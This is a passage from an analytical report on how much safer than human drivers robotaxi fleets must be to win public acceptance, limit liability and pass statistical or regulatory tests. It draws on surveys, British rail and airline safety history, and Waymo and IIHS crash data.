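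This is much lower than the Chinese and Korean figure, and the reason is unclear. The Dutch respondents saw both kinds of death side by side, which may have made it awkward to treat one victim as worth four of another. But an earlier choice experiment by Overakker, with more features in each policy, had produced weights of about 4 and 5.5, so this method does not guarantee a low figure. The Dutch sample was also small, young and well educated, and attitudes may differ between countries.

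The first group of respondents had read that conventional cars killed 600 people a year in the Netherlands and AVs killed none. The second group, about half of the respondents, instead read an expert's forecast of between 80 and 170 deaths a year from technical failures. In that group, the weight of a death from technical failure fell to 1.12, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the weight of a hacking death fell to 1.71. Huang and colleagues conclude that part of the extra weight arises because any death stands out against a record of zero, and that it should shrink as AV deaths become more common. The evidence is not very strong. About 41 per cent of the second group said they had ignored the forecast, and when the researchers modelled the effect of different forecasts, it was significant only after they excluded those people.

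If the conclusion is right, it counts against the idea that deaths a company answers for become harder to tolerate as they add up. But the policies did not name a company. A respondent who read of 150 deaths from "technical failure of the AV" may not have pictured one firm answering for all of them in court, so the experiment did not test how people react when a single company is responsible for many deaths.

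### Why people ask for more

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr reasoned that society had already balanced the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so a new one would be acceptable if it was no more dangerous than an existing one with similar benefits. By that test, a self-driving car as safe as a human driver should be acceptable. Starr also thought that people tolerate far more risk in activities they choose. Paul Slovic and other psychologists later asked people directly and found that a risk seems worse when it is new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic.

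Drivers who switch to a self-driving car give up control, which may explain some of the resistance. But taxi passengers don't control a human driver either, and pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from either kind of car. Lack of control therefore can't explain why people prefer a human taxi driver to an equally safe machine. Novelty might explain it, and if so, the preference should fade. Neither explanation depends on a company being responsible.

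Liu, Wang and Vincent tested fear and lack of trust as more immediate reasons. Students in China and South Korea read about human-driven and self-driving taxis that were equally safe. They feared the self-driving taxi more and trusted it less. Lower trust explained why they found its risks less acceptable, while fear mainly explained why they did not want to ride in it. When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, people trusted it as much as the human-driven one but still feared it more.

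People also overrate their own driving. The median respondent in Shariff and colleagues' first study thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. A driver who believes this would see a car that avoids half of all accidents as less safe than driving themselves. The respondents who thought most highly of their own driving also demanded the most safety from self-driving cars.

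The third study tested whether overconfidence causes people to demand more safety of AVs. The researchers told half of the participants that most people believe they are better than average, and gave driving as an example. Those participants rated themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers than the others did, but about as much of AVs. Overconfidence may go along with high demands on AVs without causing them, or one short lesson may be too little to undo its effect. Either way, motorists' overconfidence would be the same whoever owned the car.

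Shariff and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between the human and the machine, to algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. That term mostly describes the gap without explaining it. Their first study does show that a company's involvement doesn't explain the gap, because Uber and Lyft provided the ride in both the human and machine versions.

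Betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect us harms us, is the only proposed cause that could depend on the company. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which people awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. In another experiment, people chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself, even though the protection they gave up was a hundred times larger than the risk they avoided.

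A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one kills somebody. Shariff and colleagues therefore suggest the industry talk less about safety and more about convenience. The reaction still depends more on the promise than on the corporation, since companies make both smoke alarms and refrigerators but only smoke alarms are sold as protection.

News coverage probably adds to this. In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), the same three researchers pointed out that every major news organisation covered the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot. None of the other roughly 40,200 road deaths in the United States in 2016 got as much attention. People tend to overestimate risks that come to mind easily or arouse strong feelings, so a few famous crashes can make a technology seem more dangerous than it is. The researchers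 attributed the attention mainly to novelty. A well-known company also makes a better story, and none of the surveys can separate the two effects.

### What the polls show

Polls are easier to follow over time than the experiments, though they rarely measure how much safer people think the cars must be. AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78 per cent said they would. The share fell to 63 per cent that October, then rose to 73 per cent in April 2018, after the deaths involving Uber and Tesla. It had fallen to 55 per cent by 2022 but rose to 68 per cent a year later, according to Automotive Fleet (2023). In January 2025 it was about 60 per cent.

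In the same 2025 poll, 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent the year before (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). That rise could be chance, because the poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book, *Survey*). eDriving also reports that 74 per cent of drivers knew about robotaxis and 53 per cent would not choose to ride in one.

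Greater exposure has not clearly made people more comfortable. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars declined over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. Malfunction was the most common worry. But Broderick (2026) says in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that the public may be warming to the cars.

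People can be uneasy about self-driving cars even if they expect them to be safe. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable too, yet they tend to believe that such cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. More evidence of safety may do little to reassure people who already expect the cars to be safe.

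In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked at whether people who see bad driving around them are keener to replace human drivers. They used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Respondents had said how serious a problem speeding, drink-driving, phone use and other hazards were in their community, and whether AI would drive somebody from one place to another better or worse than a human.

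Overall, complaints about local driving were almost unrelated to ratings of AI drivers. Among people with similar attitudes to AI, those who complained more rated AI drivers very slightly higher. But people who complained more also tended to be more worried about AI in general, which cancelled most of the difference. General attitudes to AI predicted the ratings far better than complaints did. If people were mainly comparing crash risks, a low opinion of human drivers should have made more difference to their ratings.

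### What ridership shows

People who have ridden in a self-driving vehicle give better evidence than people who only imagine riding in one. In a national survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, found that roughly one in fourteen had ridden in such a vehicle. That is a substantial share for a service available in only some cities, although some respondents may have been thinking of a driverless shuttle or a demonstration ride.

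It is less clear that people become more accepting once robotaxis arrive in their city. Only 5 per cent of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted its safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). That is no higher than the national figure, but the two can't be compared directly because the Los Angeles survey asked only about recent rides, the national one counted anyone who had ever taken one, and much of the county is outside Waymo's service area. A fair comparison would ask similar people the same questions in cities with and without robotaxis, preferably before and after a launch.

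Ridership does not refute the surveys, because Waymo's passengers are riding in a car that appears to be far more than 10 per cent safer than a human driver. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo was about 12 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury claims, well above the four to five times that Chinese and Korean respondents implicitly asked for. Few passengers are likely to have looked up this figure before booking, so some might ride just as readily in a less safe car. The number of rides does not show how much less safe the car could be before they stopped.

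A company also needs the tolerance of people who don't ride in its cars. In 2026 Americans became more likely to consider using Waymo while their general impression of it got worse, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stricter safety standards and more accountability from the companies that run them, as Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll*. That poll is one of the few to cover company responsibility, but people's desire for accountability doesn't show how many times safer they want the cars to be.

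## How railways and airlines came to be held to higher standards than drivers

Railways and airlines have long answered for their passengers' deaths. Humans drive the trains and fly the planes, so if governments demand more safety from these companies than from motorists, distrust of machines can't be the main reason. Britain's railways are better documented than airlines, because officials there worked out how much it would cost to prevent each death before deciding whether to pay.

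### Two crashes in west London

In September 1997 an express train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two years later, on the same line at Ladbroke Grove, a commuter train passed a red signal and met an express almost head-on. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. According to ORR, the rail regulator, three public inquiries and 200 recommendations followed that crash, and 28 of the recommendations were about systems that stop a train when its driver doesn't.

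Engineers had already built such a system. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed and brakes if the driver is going too fast for the track or the signals. An inquiry into an earlier crash had recommended it, and British Rail, the state-owned operator, had tried it on two lines. But in March 1995 the transport minister decided against fitting it across the network because it offered poor value for money. The accidents ATP could prevent caused about 3 per cent of rail deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament. The express at Southall had ATP on board, but it was not in use. Railway Gazette reports that even Lord Cullen's inquiry into Ladbroke Grove found that the commuter train's operator had made a "reasonable" decision in 1998 not to fit ATP.

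The government chose a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. A joint inquiry into both crashes expected it to make deaths from missed signals about two thirds less likely, according to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*. Ministers put the regulations requiring TPWS before Parliament on 10 August 1999 (Hansard, 2000), eight weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash, so that crash can't explain the decision. It did lead Railtrack, which owned the track, to promise the work for 2003 instead of 2004.

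### What each prevented death cost

British officials compare the cost of a safety scheme with the "value of preventing a fatality". Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) explain this value in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. If 100,000 people would each pay an average of £20 to cut their risk of dying in the coming year by one in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one statistical death. The official value for road schemes was £1.14 million at 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002).

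*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the costs and benefits of three train protection systems. The table shows each system's net cost per death prevented, which is its cost minus the value of the damage and disruption it would avoid, divided by the number of deaths it would prevent. Congress made Positive Train Control, the American equivalent of Automatic Train Protection (ATP), compulsory in 2008 after a crash in California killed 25 people.

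| System | Total cost | Cost per death prevented | Official value of preventing a death | Cost as a multiple of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain (rejected 1995) | £482 million | £14 million | £0.78 million | 18 |
| TPWS, Britain (installed 2002–03) | £550 million | £11 million | £1.25 million | 9 |
| Positive Train Control, United States | $13.2 billion | $165 million | $6 million | 27 |

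These figures count injuries as fractions of a death. The ATP and American calculations also give less weight to deaths prevented in later years, which makes each prevented death look more expensive. TPWS seems to have worked, since Evans found that Britain had no fatal accident of the kind ATP would prevent between the installation of TPWS and early 2012.

Much larger figures circulated for the European train control system that was due to follow. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) cites £75 million per life saved for a faster version of the programme. But most of the case for the programme rested on running a better railway. Only £347 million of the £7.5 billion in benefits expected over 40 years came from safety, according to Hansard (2003), so the £75 million should not be read as the price the government put on a passenger's life. HSE's *Train Protection*,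 an official review, also found that the programme's economic analysis badly misjudged some important effects.

In Hansard (2004), the transport minister Kim Howells put the cost of saving a life at about £10 million on the railways and £100,000 on the roads. These were round numbers in a spoken answer, but they imply that the railways were spending about nine times the official value of preventing a road death to save each life, while the government could still save lives on the roads for less than a tenth of that value. So the hundredfold gap is due as much to low spending on roads as to high spending on rail. Spread-out responsibility may help to explain the low spending, since few people blame a minister for a crash at a junction that nobody improved.

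### Fear, blame and shame

An obvious complaint is that this money would save more people elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff replies in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that the complaint succeeds only if saving lives is the sole purpose of safety spending. The spending might also be meant to reduce fear, and Britons did overestimate the danger. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the average estimate of how many passengers died in train accidents each year was 99, excluding extreme guesses. The real number was about six.

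But Wolff thinks fear is only part of the explanation. He imagines two derailments that kill the same number of people and are equally likely. Bad track maintenance causes one, and the other happens because a car bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and lands on the line. Passengers have no reason to fear one more than the other, yet they will blame the railway far more for the bad maintenance and may even sympathise with it after the car accident. Standard risk analysis multiplies the harm by its probability, so it treats the two cases alike. Wolff wants it to include the cause, because blame depends mainly on the cause.

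Shame affects the people in charge. A rail company can't cut deaths on the roads, but it can try to make sure the next disaster doesn't happen on its own trains. Similarly, a regulator can't tell a company to give its safety budget to the health service, and it wants few deaths in the industry it oversees. Wolff calls this the "not on my watch" phenomenon. He adds that citizens can feel ashamed too, if they think their country should have stopped trains from running red lights by now.

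Evans describes what happens when officials know about a risk and somebody has invented a device that removes it. If they refuse the device, they accept accidents they could have prevented, and people will blame them after the next crash. The argument for adopting the device leaves out its cost, which is why Evans thinks it puts decision-makers in such a difficult position.

Rail operators also have a stricter legal duty than drivers. British employers, including rail operators, must reduce risks unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. A judge introduced that phrase in 1949, in a case about a coal miner's death, for which his widow had received £984. Evans points out that official values of life are now about 60 times that sum in real terms, but the test still seems to require spending well beyond them. Motorists have no similar duty when they decide how much to spend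 on a safer car. For TPWS, however, the government didn't rely on the test and passed regulations that made the system compulsory whether or not the test would have required it.

Wolff's account is plausible, but he doesn't measure blame or shame, and he takes no position on whether they justify the spending. The British case also differs from a lawsuit against a company because, Dyer reports, much of the money came from taxpayers through subsidies to the rail companies. Ministers were using it to protect themselves from blame, so the companies' fear of paying damages can't have been the main cause of the spending.

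### What the public said about rail deaths

In 1994, British Rail began valuing some rail deaths at 2.8 times the figure used for road deaths. The higher figure applied to accidents that could affect many people who had little control over the risk. Experienced decision-makers set the multiplier by judgement, considering six factors, including dread and the blame the industry would receive.

Chilton, Covey and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (2002), asked the public instead. In late 1998 they interviewed 130 people in small groups and asked them to choose between a programme to prevent rail deaths and one to prevent road deaths. Those who preferred one programme then said how many deaths the other would have to prevent to be equally good. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that participants valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing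 a road death.

The Ladbroke Grove crash happened shortly afterwards, so the researchers repeated the study with 150 people around London, many of them regular rail users. Despite the deaths and the news coverage, the ratio rose only to 1.003. Among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train, it was 1.16. Chilton and colleagues concluded that feelings about a risk affected people's priorities, but much less than official values implied. The railways have used the road value since 2003.

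Riddington and colleagues, whose work grew out of the joint inquiry, distrusted a result from so few people and argued that deaths in a catastrophe should count for more. A much larger study by Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, gave them little support. It surveyed nearly 3,000 people, according to Jones-Lee and Spackman, some face to face and others online. In its results, a death in a large collision caused by signal failure counted 1.18 times as much as the death of one well-behaved passenger in a train accident.

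Other answers in that survey come closer to measuring the effect of responsibility. The death of a passenger who tripped and fell from a platform while behaving responsibly counted 0.86 times as much as a single death in a train accident. Both victims were innocent and died on the railway, but the railway is usually at fault for a train accident and less often for a fall. If that explains the whole difference, the operator's responsibility adds about 16 per cent to the weight of a death. Passengers also have more control over their footing than over a train, so the true figure may be lower. The victim's own fault mattered far more. The death of an adult trespasser taking a shortcut counted 0.41 times as much as a death in a train accident, and that of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform counted 0.33 times as much.

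These surveys covered future deaths, when there was nobody yet to be angry with. A person who calmly values rail and road deaths equally may still be furious to learn after a crash that a minister had rejected a device that would have prevented it. Officials have to consider that reaction, which the surveys didn't measure.

### How airlines are made to answer for crashes

From 2000 to 2009, about 7.3 people died in American cars and light trucks for every billion miles their occupants travelled, compared with 0.07 on commercial flights. This hundredfold difference somewhat overstates how much safer flying is, because most plane crashes happen near take-off or landing and a long flight adds many fairly safe miles in between.

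Investigators, regulators and courts all put pressure on the industry. The NTSB is responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, but chooses only a few road crashes to examine. Lawyers in damages suits can use its factual findings, but not its conclusions about probable cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order every operator of the same aircraft to fix a fault, or can ground the aircraft. Victims' families can claim damages from the airline and sue the manufacturer. On international flights, most airlines owe proven damages of up to roughly $200,000 per passenger even if they did nothing wrong, and more unless they can show that they were not negligent.

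In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying, although it estimated that the uncorrected fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later. Nearly 400 planes stayed out of service for 20 months in the United States and longer in some countries.

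Different airlines had operated the two flights, but most of the blame went to Boeing, which had built the same fault into every plane. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software. Its lack of candour made its position worse, as Cruise's did when its robotaxis were suspended.

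However, the MAX is weak evidence that officials demand too much of companies. Two of the aircraft crashed in less than two years of service, a far worse record than that of other modern airliners, so grounding the MAX made passengers safer. Grounding a robotaxi fleet with a safety multiple of 10 would not make its passengers safer. The MAX is better evidence of how quickly one shared fault can ground a whole fleet, and how long it can take to get permission to return.

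### How much of the difference comes from responsibility

Trains and planes differ from cars in ways that have nothing to do with blame. Preventing deaths can be cheap in aviation because two trained pilots and one set of equipment protect a whole cabin, and controllers keep other traffic away. Airlines might therefore be far safer than cars even if everyone valued every death equally, so a low death rate is poor evidence of a higher standard. The cost of preventing one more death is better evidence, and in Britain that cost was much higher on the railways than on the roads.

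Passengers' lack of control is harder to rule out. Wolff notes that a driver can influence what happens on the road, while an air passenger relies completely on others. But Chilton and colleagues found no premium for preventing rail deaths overall. Perhaps, as they explained it, people dread train crashes more but worry less about preventing them because they are so rare.

A train or plane crash can also kill many people at once. In an earlier study, 67 per cent of the London Underground users surveyed disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Large accidents still get more news coverage and inquiries, so they may influence governments even if most people don't think each death in them matters more.

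The same companies run the trains that kill passengers, trespassers and people at level crossings, so comparing these deaths helps show whether a company's involvement is enough to bring higher safety standards. Howells said that of the 307 people who died on British railways in 2001–02, 275 were suicides or trespassers and only 15 were passengers or staff. In the United States in the 2000s, level crossings accounted for 89 per cent of rail deaths, excluding trespassers and suicides, while collisions and derailments accounted for about 3 per cent. Yet the $13.2 billion system that Congress required was meant to prevent collisions and derailments. A company's involvement was evidently not enough to attract the money. It was spent on preventing accidents in which the railway had failed and the victims had done nothing wrong, though these were also the accidents most likely to kill many people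 at once.

Responsibility did not always lead to spending, either. British Rail still ran the trains in early 1995, so blame was at least as concentrated as it was later, but the minister rejected ATP. The government made TPWS, which was cheaper, compulsory only after Southall, when it had to answer for a recent disaster.

It is therefore impossible to say precisely how much of the higher standard is due to responsibility. Judging by the surveys, responsibility adds perhaps a sixth to the value people put on preventing a death. For TPWS, the government paid about nine times the official value of preventing a death. Some of that extra must reflect the fear of being blamed, but nobody has separated this from the effects of scale, news coverage and the law.

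A robotaxi company has much in common with a railway. Its passengers can't steer, its vehicles record what they do, and it can send a software fix to the whole fleet. Evans's reasoning about preventable accidents applies especially strongly to it, because after almost any crash someone will be able to describe a software change that would have prevented it. But robotaxis share the road with other people's cars, and their fatal crashes usually kill one person. A single death is unlikely to lead to three public inquiries, although Cruise lost its permits without killing anybody. The company also has to pay for extra safety out of its fares, whereas British taxpayers paid much of the cost of TPWS.

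Disrupting rail service, like suspending a robotaxi fleet, can push passengers into ordinary cars. In 2000 a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield, killing four people. The railway imposed speed limits across the network while it checked the track. The timetable collapsed, and many passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an estimate that the switch to driving led to as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

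## How large the safety margin would have to be, and what has been shown

A self-driving fleet that is slightly safer than human drivers can save lives and still cost more in damages, or alarm more people, than human drivers do. How many times safer it must be therefore depends on what it has to achieve. The table gives this multiple for six tests. The figures for liability and acceptance come from court records and surveys, and the others require some arithmetic.

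| Test | What the fleet must achieve | Safety multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths overall | Fewer deaths per mile than human drivers | Just above 1 |
| Equal liability cost | Death claims that cost no more per mile than claims against human drivers | 1.75 to 2.5 at median payouts; 23 against a driver with minimum insurance |
| Surveyed acceptance | A risk of death that people accept as readily as the risk from human drivers | About 1.5 in the Netherlands, 4.7 in China, 5.5 in South Korea |
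| Tolerable frequency | No more than one death a year | 2.3 at Waymo's mileage in mid-2026; 23 at ten times that mileage |
| Statistical proof | 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers | Above 1 in principle; about 10 for a good chance of passing within 250 million miles |
| Engineering margin | Room for errors in the safety estimate and for public reaction | 10 to 100 |

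Even the lowest figure needs a qualification, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, it would have to be twice as safe per mile as a human driver just to avoid adding to road deaths. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

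### How often a fleet would kill somebody

If people ignore how many miles a fleet has driven, as participants in the chemical-company experiment ignored the number of trips, they will react to how often its cars kill somebody. The number of deaths in a year is

yearly deaths = human fatality rate × miles driven ÷ safety multiple

so the multiple that keeps deaths down to a given number is

safety multiple = human fatality rate × miles driven ÷ tolerated deaths per year

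If a fleet grows tenfold and the public tolerates no more deaths than before, the required safety multiple must also grow tenfold. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026 (*From the road*, 2026), which is about 208 million a year. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 2.3 deaths over that distance. The next table shows how that multiple grows with the fleet.

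| Miles driven in a year | Deaths at the human rate | Multiple for one death a year | Multiple for one death a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 million (Waymo, mid-2026) | 2.3 | 2.3 | Below 1 |
| 2.08 billion | 23 | 23 | Below 1 |
| 33 billion (1% of US driving) | 366 | 366 | 7 |
| 3.3 trillion (all US driving) | 36,640 | 36,640 | 705 |

If self-driving cars did all the driving in the United States, they would still kill about ten people a day if they were 10 times safer than human drivers, and about one a day if they were 100 times safer. For a company's cars to kill people as rarely as airlines do, they would have to be thousands of times safer than human drivers, which is probably impossible while pedestrians and cyclists share the road.

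This is the only test in which the required multiple has no upper limit, and it best captures the worry about one company answering for many deaths. It is also the most speculative, because no survey has measured how many deaths a year people would tolerate from a fleet. That number might rise as people got used to the cars. The Dutch choice experiment suggests this, because respondents who expected some AV deaths gave each one less extra weight.

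The required safety margin also depends on the number of companies. If ten firms of equal size shared the national mileage, each would have a tenth of the deaths and need a tenth of the multiple to stay below a given number of deaths. That helps only if people count each company's deaths separately. After the Wuhan breakdown, Chinese officials stopped Baidu's competitors from expanding as well.

The frequency test would be a bad safety rule because a huge fleet that saved thousands of lives would fail it, while a small fleet of far more dangerous cars could pass. A start-up whose cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers would pass easily if they drove only a million miles a year, since they would kill somebody about once every nine years.

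### How many miles it takes to prove a multiple

A company also has to show that its cars are as safe as it believes, which takes an enormous amount of driving because fatal crashes are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. Their simplest calculation uses the statistical "rule of three".

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile and it drives *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of no deaths is *e*^(−*rn*), which is 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

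At a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 3 divided by the rate is 250 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would have shown that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Showing in the same way that it was at least 10 times as safe would take 2.5 billion miles without a death, and 100 times as safe would take 25 billion. Kalra and Paddock used a slightly lower human rate and got 275 million miles to match human drivers. They pointed out that a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

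A good fleet can fail this test through bad luck. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. A fleet ten times as safe would average 0.3 deaths and have a 74 per cent chance of passing. A company that wants to prove quickly that its cars are as safe as human drivers therefore needs cars that are about ten times as safe.

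A fleet can still show parity after a death, but it has to drive farther. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs about 395 million miles. After two deaths, the 3 becomes 6.3, and the fleet needs about 525 million miles.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Koopman made a similar calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. Assuming that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, he estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. That estimate is now out of date because Waymo has grown. At 4 million miles a week, it covers 300 million miles in less than a year and a half, although 2.5 billion would still take twelve years.

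Koopman also raised a problem that fleet growth does not solve. The arithmetic assumes that the fleet stays the same, but companies keep changing the software, and an update can introduce a new defect. Miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's. A company that counted only the miles since its latest major update might never collect enough.

### An engineer's reasons for aiming at 10 or 100

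Koopman has separately argued that self-driving cars should be much safer than human drivers. Engineers design bridges to be stronger than their calculations require, in case the steel is weak or the load is heavier than expected. He wants developers of self-driving cars to leave a similar margin, and suggests that a large fleet should be about 10 times as safe as human drivers.

Some of his reasons concern measurement. Human death rates vary with the road, vehicle, region and driver's age, so a fleet that looks slightly safer than one human benchmark may be less safe than another. His other reasons relate more closely to company responsibility. People overrate their own driving, reporters cover AV crashes they would ignore if a human had been driving, and a product defect can expose a company to claims over its whole fleet.

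The figure of 100 is a design target. Before launch, developers have to predict how safe their cars will be from simulations and limited testing, and the prediction could easily be ten times too optimistic. If they aim for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers and are off by that much, the cars would still be ten times as safe.

Koopman presents both factors of 10 as round orders of magnitude and did not derive either from data. The argument is strongest before a launch, when the uncertainty is greatest. Once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles, its crash record can replace much of the prediction, and the second factor of 10 is mostly unnecessary. The margin for lawsuits and publicity is still needed, but judging by ordinary settlements, it can be far smaller than 10.

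### What governments require

In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that officials should license such systems only if they promise a positive risk balance, meaning less overall harm than human drivers would cause. Under that standard, the systems would need to be only slightly safer than human drivers, a multiple just above 1.

In Britain, self-driving cars must meet a higher standard than the average human driver, according to the government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), these must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use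 makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026).

Nobody knows how much safer than the average driver a car must be to meet the British standard, which is the safety of a careful and competent driver. The average crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so careful and competent drivers must do better than average. If they killed half as many people per mile, a car would have to be twice as safe as the average driver. Researchers can't calculate their actual rate without knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo judges how its cars handle particular conflicts by comparing them with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it says it can't turn the model into a crash rate because those mileage figures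 don't exist.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a numerical requirement. They mention an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The equivalent per mile depends on speed, as the table shows. The table's multiples compare this limit with the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be lower for European countries with safer roads.

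| Average speed | Miles per death | Deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple against the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 150 million | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 30 mph | 300 million | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 60 mph | 600 million | 0.17 | 6.6 |

An hourly limit therefore allows a robotaxi more risk per mile in slow city-centre traffic than on a motorway. This is odd, since motorways are the safest roads per mile for human drivers too, but it means a passenger faces the same risk in an hour in either place.

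The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Bennett Jones says in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, much as Britain does. It also bars software that keeps learning and modifying itself while it drives, which partly addresses Koopman's concern about a fleet that changes during the test.

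These rules set no maximum death rate. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. A GlobalAutoRegs report on the UN body's March 2026 session describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Regulators could hardly demand statistical proof before allowing any cars on the road, because it takes so many miles of driving. But this approach leaves a company with no official figure to cite after a fatal crash.

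### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 55 crashes.

Those two figures are enough to calculate the number of crashes. The exact reduction is 94.82 per cent, so 55 crashes avoided means about 58 expected and 3 observed, which gives a safety multiple of 58 ÷ 3, or about 19. With only three crashes, however, chance could have affected the result a lot. A fleet that has three crashes could plausibly have a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the 95 per cent interval for the multiple runs from about 7 to 94.

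Less serious crashes are more common, so they give a more precise result. The table shows counts and intervals for Waymo's figures, derived in the same way, along with the results of the IIHS study, which covered an earlier period.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Safety multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 3 | 58 | 19 | 7 to 94 |
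| Any reported injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 80 | 437 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Crash worth reporting to police (IIHS, 2021–24) | 64 | 203 | 3.2 | 2.5 to 4.0 |
| Non-fatal injury (IIHS, 2021–24) | 14 | 75 | 5.3 | 3.1 to 9.1 |

The IIHS study matters because Waymo did not carry it out. AV companies reported scrapes that a motorist would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' AVs and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They counted 159 that met this test, including the doubtful ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had.

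Their judgements were subjective, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the two rates were almost the same.

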